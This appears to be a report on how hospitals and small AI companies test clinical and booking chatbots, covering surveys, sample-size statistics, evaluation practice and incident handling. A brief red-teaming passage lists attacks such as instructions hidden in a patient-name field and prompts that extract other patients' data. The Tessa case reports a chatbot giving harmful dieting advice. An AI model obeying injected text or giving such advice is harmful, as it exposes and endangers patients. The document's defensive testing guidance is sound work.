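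Building a model requires someone who can test it, so the same expertise may explain why a hospital does both. The hospitals most often tested models that predict how ill an inpatient will become, and less often tested models for billing or outpatient follow-up. Nong's team suggests that hospitals consider billing and follow-up less risky. A hospital with one specialist may reasonably start with the model that can do the most harm, but billing models can also harm patients.

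### What a local test can find

The best-known test of a model on new patients involved Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs quick treatment. In a study published in 2021, outside researchers found that the model had an AUROC of 0.63, which *Moving beyond the benchmarks* (Bielick, Awwad and colleagues, 2026) describes as far below its advertised performance.

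AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk. For sepsis, it is the probability that the model gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient who does not. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. With a score of 0.63, the model puts the two patients in the wrong order 37% of the time, and a nurse who receives its alerts will see many false alarms. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues, 2026) links sepsis models without enough outside testing to so many alerts that staff respond less to patients who are getting worse.

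The 0.63 figure applies to the version of the model that the researchers tested and the patients they tested it on. Epic can revise the model, and a hospital may be able to adjust it to its own patients, so the figure is no better a guide to the model's current performance in a particular hospital than the original advertisement was, and a hospital has to repeat the test to measure that performance.

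A small hospital would get a much less precise result from the same test. Suppose a small hospital admits 1,000 patients a year, 30 of whom develop sepsis, and a large one admits 20,000, of whom 600 do. If both measure an AUROC of 0.63, a standard formula gives a margin of error of about 0.11 for the small hospital and about 0.02 for the large one.

| Hospital | Patients with sepsis | Measured AUROC | Plausible range |
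|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30 | 0.63 | 0.52 to 0.74 |
| Large | 600 | 0.63 | 0.61 to 0.65 |

The small hospital could still reject a claim that the model scores 0.80 on its patients, but it could not tell a mediocre model from a nearly useless one. Testing for bias would be harder still, because if three of the 30 patients belonged to a minority group, one missed case would change the result for that group by 33 percentage points. Even an excellent specialist could not solve this problem, because the hospital has too few patients. It could combine several years of data, but the patients and the model might have changed over that time.

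Bielick and colleagues acknowledge that local testing of rare conditions may be statistically impossible. They suggest that hospitals pool data with similar hospitals, rely on regional or national tests while recording the uncertainty, or restrict the AI to common conditions. They also want AI suppliers to provide ready-made tools for local tests and governments to pay for shared testing services. They ask whether a community hospital that can't afford local testing should use the AI at all.

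There is a good argument for that caution, since the hospitals least able to test a model often treat the patients a faulty one is most likely to harm. But giving up a model also has a downside, which depends on what the hospital would do without it. A large hospital with a specialist team on every ward may lose little by switching off a mediocre sepsis alert. A rural hospital with one doctor on duty at night might lose more, or it might gain because the doctor would no longer have to answer false alarms. Nobody can settle this from the AUROC, which measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, not what happens to them after an alert.

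Hospital staff can find some problems without statistics. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* describes a scheduling tool in the records system at the University of California, San Francisco. It predicted which patients would miss their appointments and double-booked their slots. Clinicians noticed that its predictions used ethnicity, financial class and body mass index. Patients whom the tool had marked as unreliable but who came anyway had to share their time with someone else. Instead of double-booking these patients, the hospital offered them flexible times, video appointments or help with transport and childcare. To spot the problem, the clinicians needed to know which data the tool used and to think about who would end up in the double-booked slots. A hospital with 25 beds can do the same if the supplier tells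 it which data the model uses.

Hospitals need to test their models more than once, because models get worse as patients and treatments change. Bielick and colleagues cite a study that followed four models over two and a half years and 1.83 million records. Their performance declined gradually, most noticeably at one year. A model that works well can also appear less accurate in later tests. If an alert leads a doctor to treat an infection early and the patient never develops sepsis, the alert looks like a false alarm in the data. Testing after deployment therefore needs someone who understands both the ward and the statistics. Only 38% of independent hospitals with predictive AI did such tests for most of their models.

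### Weak points of the survey

Hospitals report on their own testing, and the person who answers is often responsible for the systems. The AHA also sets no minimum for what counts as an evaluation, so a hospital that compares a year of predictions with patients' records can give the same answer as one that looks at 20 cases.

In 2024, 15% of respondents did not know whether their hospital had tested its models for accuracy, 21% whether it had tested them for bias, and 18% whether it had tested them after deployment. A hospital is unlikely to act on a test that its head of IT does not know about. The health department excluded hospitals that did not know whether they used predictive AI from its figures for use, but it is less clear how it treated "don't know" answers in its figures for testing. For accuracy, 82% of hospitals had tested at least some of their models. Adding the 15% that did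 not know gives 97%, which suggests that the department counted the "don't know" hospitals as not testing. If it excluded them instead, including them would lower the share of hospitals that tested all or most of their models from 71% to about 60%.

The wording of a survey question can change the answers by more than the difference between small and large hospitals. In 2024, 71% of hospitals reported predictive AI built into their records system. In 2025, the American Hospital Association asked separately about AI inside and outside the records system, and 57% reported AI inside it. Hospitals probably did not remove that much predictive AI in one year. The published figures also treat "don't know" answers differently, which may explain some of the fall. Comparing types of hospital within one year is therefore safer than comparing figures across years.

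The survey also shows only that testing is correlated with group membership, money and certain records systems. A well-run hospital may be both more attractive to a group and more careful with AI, in which case joining didn't cause the testing. Following the same hospitals before and after they join a group would better show whether joining leads to testing.

None of the surveys measured harm to patients. A hospital that tests all its models but ignores the results may do worse than one that tests none but lets experienced nurses overrule the models. The sepsis example makes it plausible that testing prevents harm, but nobody has used the survey data to show that patients fare better in hospitals that test. There is little research on how hospitals govern AI. Conteh and colleagues searched four databases for work published since 2017 and found only 22 suitable studies among 1,065 records.

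### Generative AI in hospitals that do not test

Hospitals started to use generative AI, which writes text, before most of them had a complete routine for testing predictive models. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) used the 2024 survey to compare hospitals' use of generative AI with their testing of predictive models in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*. Of the 2,174 hospitals in their analysis, 31.5% had generative AI in their records system and another 24.7% planned to have it within a year.

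About a third of the hospitals that used predictive models (32.6%) ran none of the three tests on most of those models. Of that third, 28% already used generative AI. That is about 7% of general hospitals nationwide, or roughly 300. These hospitals may have tested a few of their predictive models. They may also have tested their generative AI, but the study did not cover that testing.

Hospitals that did not test were less likely than average to use generative AI, however. Only 28% used it, compared with 40% of all hospitals with predictive models, and more than half had no plans to use it within a year. Use was highest, at 61%, among hospitals that did exactly one of the three tests for most of their models. Among hospitals that did all three, 40% used generative AI and another 40% planned to within a year. After adjusting for other differences, Everson and colleagues found that hospitals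 doing all three tests were 12 percentage points less likely than hospitals doing one to be among the first users rather than those planning to follow. They think that some careful hospitals were waiting for better evidence.

Experience with predictive models only partly prepares a hospital to test generative AI. A prediction that a patient will develop sepsis proves right or wrong within days, and a computer can count the results. But when generative AI writes up a conversation between a doctor and a patient, checking the note takes someone who reads it and knows what the patient said. A hospital with an excellent data analyst may still have no doctor with time to do this.

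Large hospitals used generative AI more often than small ones, 42% against 27%. The difference disappeared when Everson and colleagues adjusted for the records system, finances, use of predictive AI and other characteristics. Large hospitals were then 1.5 percentage points less likely to use generative AI or plan to use it within a year, with a margin of error of about seven points. Belonging to a hospital group made no clear difference either. Hospitals with Epic's records system were 22 points more likely to use generative AI or plan to than hospitals with Oracle's.

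The model behind this result held constant whether a hospital already used and tested predictive AI, which could hide the effect of belonging to a group. For example, joining a group might give a hospital the money for predictive AI, which might then make generative AI easy to add. The result supports the conclusion that the number of beds alone doesn't explain much, but not that belonging to a group is irrelevant.

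In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed survey answers that 2,203 hospitals gave between April and October 2025. Hospitals in groups were 16 percentage points more likely than independent ones to use generative AI, Epic's customers were 20 points more likely than other hospitals, and large hospitals were more likely than small ones. The analysis did not adjust for hospitals' earlier experience with predictive AI.

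In 2025, 77% of hospitals used generative AI, which Richwine and colleagues describe as more than double the 2024 rate. This somewhat exaggerates the growth, because the 2024 figure included only AI in the records system. Use of that kind of AI rose from 31.5% in 2024 to 61% in 2025, a little above the 56% of hospitals that had it or planned to in 2024. The most common use of generative AI, in 73% of hospitals, was writing up conversations between doctors and patients.

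Testing may have become harder for small hospitals as a result. Of the hospitals with generative AI, 85% got some of it from an outside supplier other than their records company, compared with 68% of those with predictive AI. Each extra supplier gives a hospital another product to examine and another company to question. Chatbots for patients, the kind of product the invented clinic group bought, were in use at 32% of hospitals, and 83% of those hospitals got them only from sources other than the records company.

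Critical access hospitals are rural hospitals with at most about 25 beds, far from any other hospital. In 2025 they were 8 percentage points less likely than other hospitals to use predictive AI, after adjustment, but there was no clear difference for generative AI. Some of them may therefore be starting with generative AI without ever having had to test a predictive model.

Richwine and colleagues did not report how many hospitals tested their AI in 2025. The questionnaire, the American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025), includes questions about the share of a hospital's AI tools for which it has information on the training data, test results and intended use, with separate answers for predictive and generative AI. The American Hospital Association (2026) kept questions on AI in its 2026 survey.

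### Large groups without a place to test

Even large organisations often lack the means to test AI properly. In August 2026 the Center for Connected Medicine, part of the Pittsburgh hospital group UPMC, and the research firm KLAS published a survey of health systems (hospital groups). According to UPMC (2026), 92% test AI from outside suppliers before using it, but only 44% have a dedicated data platform or other environment for such tests.

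The percentages come from very few people. Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, reports a sample of 27 health systems, 93% of which used AI from outside suppliers. That is 25 systems, which matches the number of executives in Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*, an article about the same report. So 23 of the 25 tested such AI before use, and 11 had a test environment. With so few answers, the true share with a test environment could be anywhere from about a quarter to almost two thirds, even if the sample were random.

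Some health systems run formal test cases with the supplier and need a manager's signature before they go ahead. Others try the product in a small pilot or compare its output with a person's, for example by having both choose billing codes for the same patient. Tests can also run in a copy of the live records system, where a faulty model cannot affect anyone's care. Some executives found it difficult to test AI inside a supplier's own platform or to test it on their own data. So AI built into a records system, though convenient, may be harder to examine.

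UPMC has an interest in the subject because it built Ahavi, a platform for testing outside AI on patient data without names, but the finding fits the national survey. In 2024, 76% of group hospitals had tested the accuracy of most of their predictive models, though these executives' answers suggest that some of the tests were informal. *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2025) reports a larger survey of 233 health systems, in which 88% used AI and 17% had both a mature governance structure and a fully formed AI strategy.

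The executives also named practical problems: 17 cited reliance on spreadsheets that staff fill in by hand, 14 cited data definitions that differ between departments, and 11 cited shortages of skilled staff or other resources. If the emergency department and the intensive care unit record the start of sepsis differently, even a good specialist will first have to spend weeks working out which patients had sepsis and when it began. Small hospitals may have an advantage here because they have fewer departments whose definitions could differ.

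### AI committees in small hospitals

A hospital without a specialist can still decide who examines a new AI tool and what they ask. In the 2024 survey, 66% of hospitals with predictive AI made a committee or task force responsible for evaluating it, 60% made department heads responsible, and only 41% named IT staff. Three quarters named more than one of these groups, which may mean that the checks are thorough or that each group expects another to do them.

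North Country Hospital in Newport, Vermont, is a critical access hospital almost two hours from the nearest major medical centre. It has no chief AI officer or data science department. *AI Governance Is No Longer Optional*, by Batchelder and Dale, describes how its AI committee began. In early 2025 the hospital was considering a tool that listens to appointments and writes the notes, and doctors asked whether patients had to agree to it. The ethics committee recommended requiring patients' consent and setting up a group to deal with AI in general.

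The committee includes clinicians, IT and compliance staff, managers and a medical ethicist. Anyone who wants a new tool fills in a form that covers its purpose, the patient data it needs, its risks and cost, and who will be responsible for it. The supplier answers questions about how it maintains the tool and how it tested it, including for bias. The committee then recommends approval, approval with conditions or a delay. Before the tool goes live, the process includes checks on staff training, data security and measures of success. Afterwards the responsible manager reports the results, and the committee reviews the tool every year and after major updates.

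A 25-bed hospital can copy most of this, because it needs forms and meetings more than technical skill. The yearly review also fits the finding that models decline noticeably after about a year. However, the article doesn't describe the hospital running a model on its own patients' records before approving it. The committee mainly judges the supplier's evidence, so it could approve a model that was honestly tested on city patients but fails in Newport. The article was also sponsored by the consultancy Batchelder runs, and Dale co-chairs the committee. It gives no figures on how many tools the committee has rejected or what its reviews have found.

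The committee has a fast track for administrative tools that play no direct part in patient care. This avoids unnecessary meetings, but it could let a dangerous tool through. The invented clinic group's booking chatbot might well have qualified. It would help to add a question to the form, such as whether patients can type messages into the tool.

Other small hospitals give the work to an existing group. In the American Hospital Association's *Closing the Digital Divide*, a Microsoft-sponsored round table with hospital leaders in early 2026, the head of Winona Health in Minnesota said AI came under the hospital's ordinary IT governance and the hospital had only recently written its first AI policy. Iowa Specialty Hospital left AI mostly to its cybersecurity team and described its policies as "essentially at square one". Schneck Medical Center in Indiana had gone further. An executive committee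 there classifies every use of AI as low, medium or high risk and requires a new check of each tool every year.

Some independent hospitals get help from a larger one through their records system. Iowa Specialty Hospital uses the University of Iowa's system and benefits from the university's checks on suppliers. Such a hospital counts as independent in the national survey although part of its testing happens elsewhere. Grande Ronde Hospital in Oregon also gets its records system from a larger institution, but it sometimes receives new tools without having a say and sometimes needs permission to use a tool it wants. Because Iowa Specialty Hospital is small and can move quickly, it tries out some of Epic's new features before the larger system adopts them. Its patients are then among the first to be affected if a feature goes wrong.

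Aaron Grigg, a doctor at Grande Ronde, suggested an inexpensive check for AI tools that write up appointments. He wants to see how much of each note the doctor changes before signing it. A doctor who never changes anything may not be reading the notes. A small hospital could then ask a colleague to listen to ten of that doctor's appointments, with the patients' agreement, and compare them with the notes. Ten appointments are too few to give a reliable error rate, but the comparison could reveal a missing allergy or a drug that nobody prescribed.

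## How small companies test AI products

No national survey covers testing at software companies the way the American Hospital Association's survey covers hospitals, so researchers have had to ask the companies directly, mostly by interviewing one or two dozen people. Many of them work for firms like the hypothetical 25-person company that makes the booking chatbot. Nobody outside the company is likely to test how that chatbot handles patients' messages, because this depends partly on the company's own instructions, data and settings.

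*Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (Hopkins and Booth, 2021) is an early account of testing on a small budget. Hopkins and Booth interviewed 17 people at start-ups, listed companies outside the technology industry, a city government and an investment firm. Seven worked for organisations in the smallest size category, generally those with fewer than 15 employees.

Hopkins and Booth drew six themes from the interviews. Users and managers expected results the companies could not afford, such as translations as good as Google's. Nearly all interviewees worried about biased models, but none had an effective way to evaluate fairness. Many used models they could not explain, and made do with trying different inputs and looking at the outputs. Interviewees also struggled to communicate with colleagues who knew little about data, and they never finished revising their models. Most felt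 privacy law had hardly affected their work.

Lack of money made several of these problems worse. One start-up's model, trained on videos of dogs, sometimes got unpredictably worse after the company added new videos and retrained it. A large company can train several versions on the same data and keep the best one, but the start-up could not pay for that. It could store its old models and datasets only because Google had given it cloud credits.

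These interviews took place before most companies could build on a ready-made language model. Companies that buy access to such a model avoid the cost of training one, but the supplier decides when the model changes. The sample also probably leaves out the least careful companies. Several declined to take part because they "don't do ML" (machine learning), a phrase Hopkins and Booth often heard from companies that advertised machine learning.

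### Choosing what to test

A specialist starts with the outcomes a product must avoid. *Results-Actionability Gap* (Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) describes a data scientist who lists these outcomes, works out which hazards lead to them, and turns each hazard into a requirement with its own tests. If a test fails, the team knows which requirement the product has broken. For the invented chatbot, the outcome to avoid might be a patient with an emergency waiting for days. The hazard is that the chatbot treats a message about symptoms as an ordinary appointment request. The requirement is that messages about symptoms go to a person, and the tests are messages about chest pain, some misspelt or in another language.

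A team without a specialist tends to start by testing what the product is meant to do. The invented company tested whether bookings landed in the right slot, and they did. Some of the people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed had tested only the "happy path", in which the user does what the designer expected, and some found it hard to imagine what users would ask. These gaps in testing are easy to overlook because they don't lower any score. A chatbot can book correctly 98% of the time without anyone having tested how it responds to a user who mentions chest pain.

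In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 developers who build on other people's models and surveyed 86. Most knew well that AI can leak data or give biased answers, so ignorance of the risks does not seem to be the main reason their precautions were often inadequate. The precautions were weakest when developers were preparing a project and choosing a model, and they varied greatly between developers. The developers blamed a lack of concrete guidance more than anything else. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) found something similar among product managers, who decide what a product should do. About 80% of those surveyed had adopted at least one responsible AI practice, but the most common ones, such as quickly checking whether an answer looked right, took little time and needed nobody else's help.

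### Collecting test cases

The best test messages come from real users. A specialist would ask the clinics for a sample of past messages, remove the names, and add dangerous cases that are probably too rare to appear in the sample. She would also set some messages aside and not look at them while improving the chatbot. Otherwise the team could adjust the chatbot's instructions until it handled every test message well, and still learn little about how it handles others.

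Small teams often write their own test cases. Ten of Hopkins and Booth's 17 interviewees relied on cases they had picked by hand, a method one called "weak but useful". Larger teams often have no fixed set of tests either. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with the teams behind 20 AI agents, which are systems that carry out several steps of a task with some independence. The agents were in use or in a final pilot, and 15 of the teams had no set of test tasks with expected answers. Only five of the 20 teams worked for start-ups, so this is mainly evidence about larger organisations.

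The other five teams built their own test sets. One had experts write the answers, and four used material they already had, such as support tickets and logs. Some teams in regulated fields spent months collecting and labelling data. The invented company could get most of the benefit much faster, since its customers' receptionists could probably write down 50 awkward phone calls from memory in an afternoon.

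When a team writes its own test messages, they tend to reflect how the team writes. An engineer types one clear request at a time, while a patient may ask for an appointment, mention a rash and complain about the car park in the same message. One interviewee in van der Maden and colleagues' study, from an organisation with fewer than five people, had built a chatbot that supports training. The team saw nothing wrong with its tone until a young Black woman tried it and found it patronising. Asking her took no specialist knowledge, but someone had to think of asking a person unlike the team.

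### What thirty messages can show

Suppose the invented company's engineer sends the chatbot 30 messages and every answer is fine. If the chatbot fails on a share *p* of all messages, the chance that 30 randomly chosen messages all pass is (1 − *p*)^30. At a failure rate of 10%, that chance is about 4%, so a rate that high is unlikely. At 1%, it is 74%, so the test would usually miss the problem.

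The usual standard is 95% confidence, which means ruling out any failure rate that would have produced no failures in the test less than 5% of the time. After *n* messages without a failure, the highest failure rate not ruled out is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 divided by *n*. The table applies this formula to a chatbot that handles 10,000 conversations a month, counting one message per conversation.

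| Test messages, all passed | Failure rates ruled out | Failures a month that remain possible |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Above 22% | About 2,200 |
| 30 | Above about 10% | About 1,000 |
| 300 | Above 1% | About 100 |
| 3,000 | Above 0.1% | About 10 |

The first row covers the dozen messages that the clinic group's practice manager tried. Neither her test nor the engineer's shows that the chatbot fails hundreds of times a month, because both are too small to distinguish it from a chatbot that never fails.

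The calculation also assumes that the test messages are a random sample of what users write. If the engineer made them up, the real failure rate could be higher than the table allows. Sending the same message 30 times doesn't count as testing 30 messages, but repeating each one a few times still helps because a language model can answer the same question differently each time. One of van der Maden and colleagues' interviewees had a model that worked "two times in five", so a single attempt would have had a 40% chance of making it look reliable.

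Random samples are a poor way to find rare dangers. If one conversation in 500 mentions chest pain, the chatbot handles 20 such conversations a month, and a random sample of 300 conversations has a 55% chance of containing none. The engineer should therefore test chest pain separately. If the chatbot answers 30 varied messages about chest pain correctly, up to about two patients a month could still get a wrong answer. If it answers 300 correctly, that falls to up to about one patient every five months.

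The invented company's engineer spends half of each week on testing. Reading 300 answers at two minutes each would take her ten hours, so she could do it before every major release. Reading 3,000 would take her five weeks, more than most small companies could spare, so she would need a computer to score some of the answers.

### Scoring the answers

A short program can check some answers, for example by confirming that the appointment exists and that the chatbot gave the right address. Deciding whether an answer is clear or suitably cautious takes judgement. A specialist would write down what counts as a failure before reading any answers, and have two people score the same answers to see how often they disagree.

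Many teams begin with informal tests. Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025, six from organisations with fewer than 50 people and seven from organisations with more than 500. Twelve of the 19 began with "vibe checks", trying the product and noting how it felt. These checks can be fairly systematic. A designer of a creative writing assistant, in an organisation of fewer than five people, ran the same kind of prompt for many characters, read the lines aloud, and entered marks out of ten in a spreadsheet.

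The most widely quoted figure on scoring comes from a survey by Pan and colleagues, in which 74% of teams relied on people to check results. Another 52% used an AI model to score answers, and 42% used fixed rules. Teams could name several methods, and 39% combined a model with human checks. The survey received 306 responses, 86 of them about agents in use or in a pilot, but only 31 respondents answered this question. The 74% therefore represents 23 teams, and its margin of error would be about 15 percentage points even if the sample were random. The sample was not random, because the researchers recruited people at AI events, through an online course and through their own networks.

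The 74% also covers two different activities. In some teams, experts score answers during development. In others, a person approves each result while the agent is in use, as when an engineer decides whether to carry out a repair the agent suggests. Approving results can prevent harm, but the team learns little about the failure rate unless somebody counts the rejections.

Some larger surveys come from companies that sell tools. Pan and colleagues mention a survey of 1,300 professionals by LangChain, whose software was the most common framework for building agents among their own respondents. A toolmaker probably reaches its own users more easily than other teams, and it benefits if testing looks both widespread and difficult. Pan and colleagues' study also has commercial ties, since some of the researchers work for IBM or the bank Intesa Sanpaolo, and several technology companies supported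 the work with gifts.

Using a second model as a judge would let the invented company score 3,000 answers overnight, although the judge makes mistakes too. If it misses one failure in five at random, a clean result on 300 messages rules out failure rates above 1.25% instead of 1%, which is a small difference. A more serious problem is a judge that misses every failure of one kind, because testing more messages would not reveal it. For example, both models might treat an appointment on Thursday as an acceptable offer to a patient with chest pain. In Pan and colleagues' interviews, every team with an AI judge also used human reviewers. Two of the teams sent answers that the judge scored with low confidence to experts and checked a random sample of the rest.

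Developers also need to be able to use a score to improve the product. Seventeen of the 19 people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed had trouble turning results into changes. One, from a small organisation that makes a product for local government, said that a score of 4.6 out of ten is hard to act on if you don't know what caused it. The instructions may be unclear, the search function may have found the wrong document, or the model may have misread the right one. A specialist would change one part at a time, for instance by giving the model the right document by hand. If the answer is still wrong, the search function is not the only problem.

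Manual checks are common in rich companies too. Van der Maden and colleagues cite a study at Microsoft, based on 26 interviews and 332 survey responses, in which teams spent 76.6% of their testing effort on manual work and only 36.3% had proper evaluation mechanisms. A small company probably lacks someone who can tell when manual checks are no longer enough.

### Attacking the product

Red-teaming the hypothetical chatbot would include asking it for another patient's appointments, hiding instructions in the patient-name field, and pressing it repeatedly over a long conversation. A specialist records every attempt and rates how serious each success is. A team without a specialist may spend an afternoon "hammering" the system, to use a word from one description in van der Maden and colleagues' study. This finds obvious faults, and automated tools can add thousands of known attacks at little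 cost.

The sample-size calculation does not apply to deliberate attacks, because attackers do not choose messages at random. If one wording in 100,000 makes the chatbot reveal patients' names, 300 random messages will almost certainly miss it. But an attacker who finds that wording can use it repeatedly and share it with others.

A small company may gain more from limiting what its product can do than from testing it with more attacks. If a chatbot has no access to other patients' records, no wording can make it reveal them. Of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, six let their agents read data but not change anything, and three run agents in a separate copy of the system. The same teams generally gave less attention to security than to the quality of answers. In the survey, 69% of the agents that respondents described retrieved confidential or sensitive data, though fewer than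 30 people answered that question.

### Deciding whether to release

A release threshold is a rule, set before testing, about which results stop a release. For the booking chatbot, the rule might allow up to six wrong bookings in 300 but no mistakes in handling symptoms. The rule determines how many tests are needed. A company that wants 95% confidence that the chatbot fails on fewer than 2% of messages needs to test 149 messages with no failures. In a test of 30 messages, one failure is a rate of 3.3%, already above the 2% limit.

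Teams without a rule tend to look at the result first and then discuss whether it is good enough. A practitioner told van der Maden and colleagues about measuring "groundedness", or whether an answer rests on the documents the system was given. She asked whether her company would withdraw the product if the scores were bad. Nobody answered, and the developers offered to "monitor for trends". Another interviewee said that when test results arrive late in development, the team launches anyway and the known faults are never fixed.

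Both of these people worked for organisations with more than 500 employees, so large organisations do not necessarily set a threshold. In a company of 25, the founder can set one in a single meeting, but she may also have promised a customer or an investor that the product would be ready on Monday. Hopkins and Booth report that teams frequently used a model's accuracy to reassure investors, and sometimes put off collecting more varied data because it might lower that accuracy. A written rule would not remove this pressure, but the founder would at least have to notice that she was breaking it.

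### When the model changes

Companies that build on someone else's model have to retest their products when the supplier replaces it. A newer model may be better in general but worse for a particular product, because the team adjusted its instructions to the old model. One team interviewed by Pan and colleagues kept running older models alongside the new ones because switching could break its agents.

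Before a company switches to a new version of an AI model, a specialist can run the old and new versions on a saved set of test messages and compare the results, while a team without a specialist may try only a few messages. Suppose the old model fails on 2% of messages and the new one on 4%, and chance decides which messages fail. The new model would do at least as well as the old one in about half of tests with 30 messages, and in about one in ten tests with 300. At 10,000 conversations a month, the switch would cause 200 extra failures, which the company might blame on its own latest change to the product.

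Even a small test set is more useful if the team compares the old and new models' answers one by one, not just their total scores. If the old model sent a message about chest pain to a receptionist and the new one offers an appointment, that difference alone is reason enough to delay the switch.

To do this, somebody has to keep the old messages, answers and settings. Only four companies in Hopkins and Booth's study kept thorough records of their model versions, and one start-up said it was "too early" to invest in this. Much of what teams knew about their models existed only in conversations and code. In van der Maden and colleagues' later study, six of the 19 interviewees described writing down their test methods for future use. If the invented company's engineer leaves without writing hers down, her successor will have to rediscover the chatbot's weak points.

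### Small teams that need little testing

Van der Maden and colleagues argue that informal checks are often a sensible response to language models, not just a sign of poor practice. Many questions have no single correct answer, and a person may notice that a text sounds wrong even when no metric shows a problem. One interviewee called vibe checks "irreplaceable". The same person said testing should be proportional to what is at stake, which is a good reason for some companies to test very little.

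Small teams have an advantage in acting on user feedback. In a large company, a complaint to customer service may take months to reach an engineer, whereas in a company of five an engineer may read it herself and change the product the same day. User feedback is much cheaper than formal testing, as Hopkins and Booth's interviewees pointed out, and it shows which errors matter to people. It can also show that a suspected fault isn't one. An interviewee in van der Maden and colleagues' study had watched people try a voice system, and its developers took one strange response for a bug while the user who got it was delighted.

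A hypothetical company of five people has a product that drafts descriptions of goods for 40 online shops. The product writes 200 texts a week, and each shop owner reads a text before publishing it. One of the founders can also read all 200. A bad text wastes a minute of the shop owner's time, and she will probably complain if it happens often. The company would learn little from 300 test messages that it could not learn from a week and a half of normal work.

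The booking chatbot meets almost none of these conditions. Nobody can read 10,000 conversations a month, and a patient who gets an appointment on Thursday may not know that the chatbot should have sent her to a person. If 1% of conversations go wrong and one affected patient in 50 complains, the company hears about two of its 100 failures a month. It can correct a fault within a day of recognising it, but dozens of patients might have the same problem before one complains.

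Having a person check the output, as the shop owners do, is a good safeguard only if that person has the time and knowledge to disagree with the system. Five of Hopkins and Booth's interviewees relied on people to overrule a wrong model. This worried Hopkins and Booth because earlier research showed that people tend to go along with a model even when they would have done better alone. One of the five worked for a company that helps doctors make diagnoses. He considered the model's blind spots low risk because an error would lead to a $300 procedure instead of one costing $50 to $60, though the patient having the procedure might disagree.

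These studies also don't show how often small teams are right to test lightly. They record what people say about their work, and none compares how often products fail with and without a specialist tester. These limits are common in the field. Of the 161 studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed, only three observed practitioners at work and only two ran controlled experiments. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (2026) notes that most research on how teams develop such products relies on people's recollections or on aggregated data.

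A chatbot that only books appointments still accepts any sentence a patient types, so its narrow purpose helps less than it seems to. The invented company could narrow the product by having patients choose a clinic and time from a menu and sending anything they type to a receptionist. That would leave the language model little to do, and some customers might prefer a more capable chatbot. If the company keeps the text box, it could let the chatbot answer only when it recognises a plain request for an appointment. The engineer could then use most of her 300 messages to check that decision, including whether the chatbot notices a symptom in an otherwise ordinary request.

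## Finding and handling AI incidents

No practical amount of testing can rule out every failure, so somebody has to find and deal with the ones that remain. When the invented clinic group's chatbot offered a woman with chest pain an appointment on Thursday, a receptionist happened to notice. Nobody looked for other patients in the same situation, because no one was responsible for doing so.

### What each stage needs

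The table lists the records and authority staff would need at each stage of handling such an incident, and what tends to happen if nobody has the job.

| Stage | Records | Authority | If nobody has the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Conversations, bookings, complaints | Access to the supplier's logs | A patient or colleague notices by luck |
| Judging severity | Earlier complaints, number of similar messages | Permission to interrupt other people's work | Every case looks like a one-off |
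| Stopping the system | A list of places where it runs, the supplier's emergency number | Power to switch it off without asking first | It keeps running while staff look for somebody who may decide |
| Telling people | Contact details of patients, supplier and authorities | Power to admit a fault on the group's behalf | Staff tell only each other |
| Changing the system | The failed message, the settings at the time, dates of all changes | Control of the settings, or a contract that obliges the supplier to act | The supplier corrects one sentence |

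Staff can sometimes start one stage before finishing the previous one. The chatbot gets about 20 messages a month that mention chest pain, so if the supplier takes three days to find the cause, about two more patients with chest pain will write to it. Switching it off for those three days would move about 1,000 conversations to the telephone. If there are enough receptionists to take the calls, it makes sense to stop the chatbot first and judge the severity afterwards. Otherwise, callers with chest pain might wait in a queue, and it may be safer to keep the chatbot running but send every message about symptoms to a person. This is hard to work out during an incident, so the clinic group would do better to decide it before the chatbot goes live.

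Different organisations usually hold the records needed to investigate an AI incident. With a clinic chatbot, for example, the clinic group knows what happened to the patient, the product company has the logs and settings, and the developer knows whether it changed the model that week. A practice manager may have the authority to switch the chatbot off but no way to find out how many patients got the same answer.

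### The Tessa chatbot

A case from 2023 went through all of these stages. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a US charity, offered a chatbot called Tessa, meant to help prevent eating disorders. The clinical psychologist Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft helped lead the team that built it with NEDA funding. The version they tested could only give prewritten answers. Cass, a company that makes mental health chatbots, ran Tessa for NEDA free of charge.

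In 2022 Cass upgraded its systems and added a feature that let Tessa write new answers with generative AI, according to WYSU's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023). Michiel Rauws, the founder of Cass, says NEDA's contract covered the change. Liz Thompson, NEDA's chief executive, says that nobody told the charity about it and that NEDA would not have approved it. In a statement quoted in Cheddar News' *How chatbots are replacing humans on eating disorder help line*, NEDA said its arrangement with Cass left "zero opportunity for generative programming".

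The first known complaint about the chatbot Tessa came in October 2022 from Monika Ostroff, who ran another eating disorder charity. Tessa had told her to avoid "unhealthy" foods and choose healthy snacks such as fruit, advice that can harm people with eating disorders. The wording soon disappeared. Rauws says it was part of the prewritten text, but Fitzsimmons-Craft says her team did not write it. A dated record of every change to Tessa's answers would have shown where the wording came from.

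Rauws says there was a second event early in 2023, when NEDA reported an answer that fell outside its guidelines, this time from the generative feature, and Cass dealt with it straight away. Thompson says she does not know which event he means. If he is right, somebody at NEDA had already seen an answer that no expert had written, and anyone who knew that Tessa was supposed to give only prewritten answers could have worked out that the system had changed. In that case, either the information did not reach the chief executive or she had forgotten it by June. Both would have been much less likely if the two organisations had shared an incident log.

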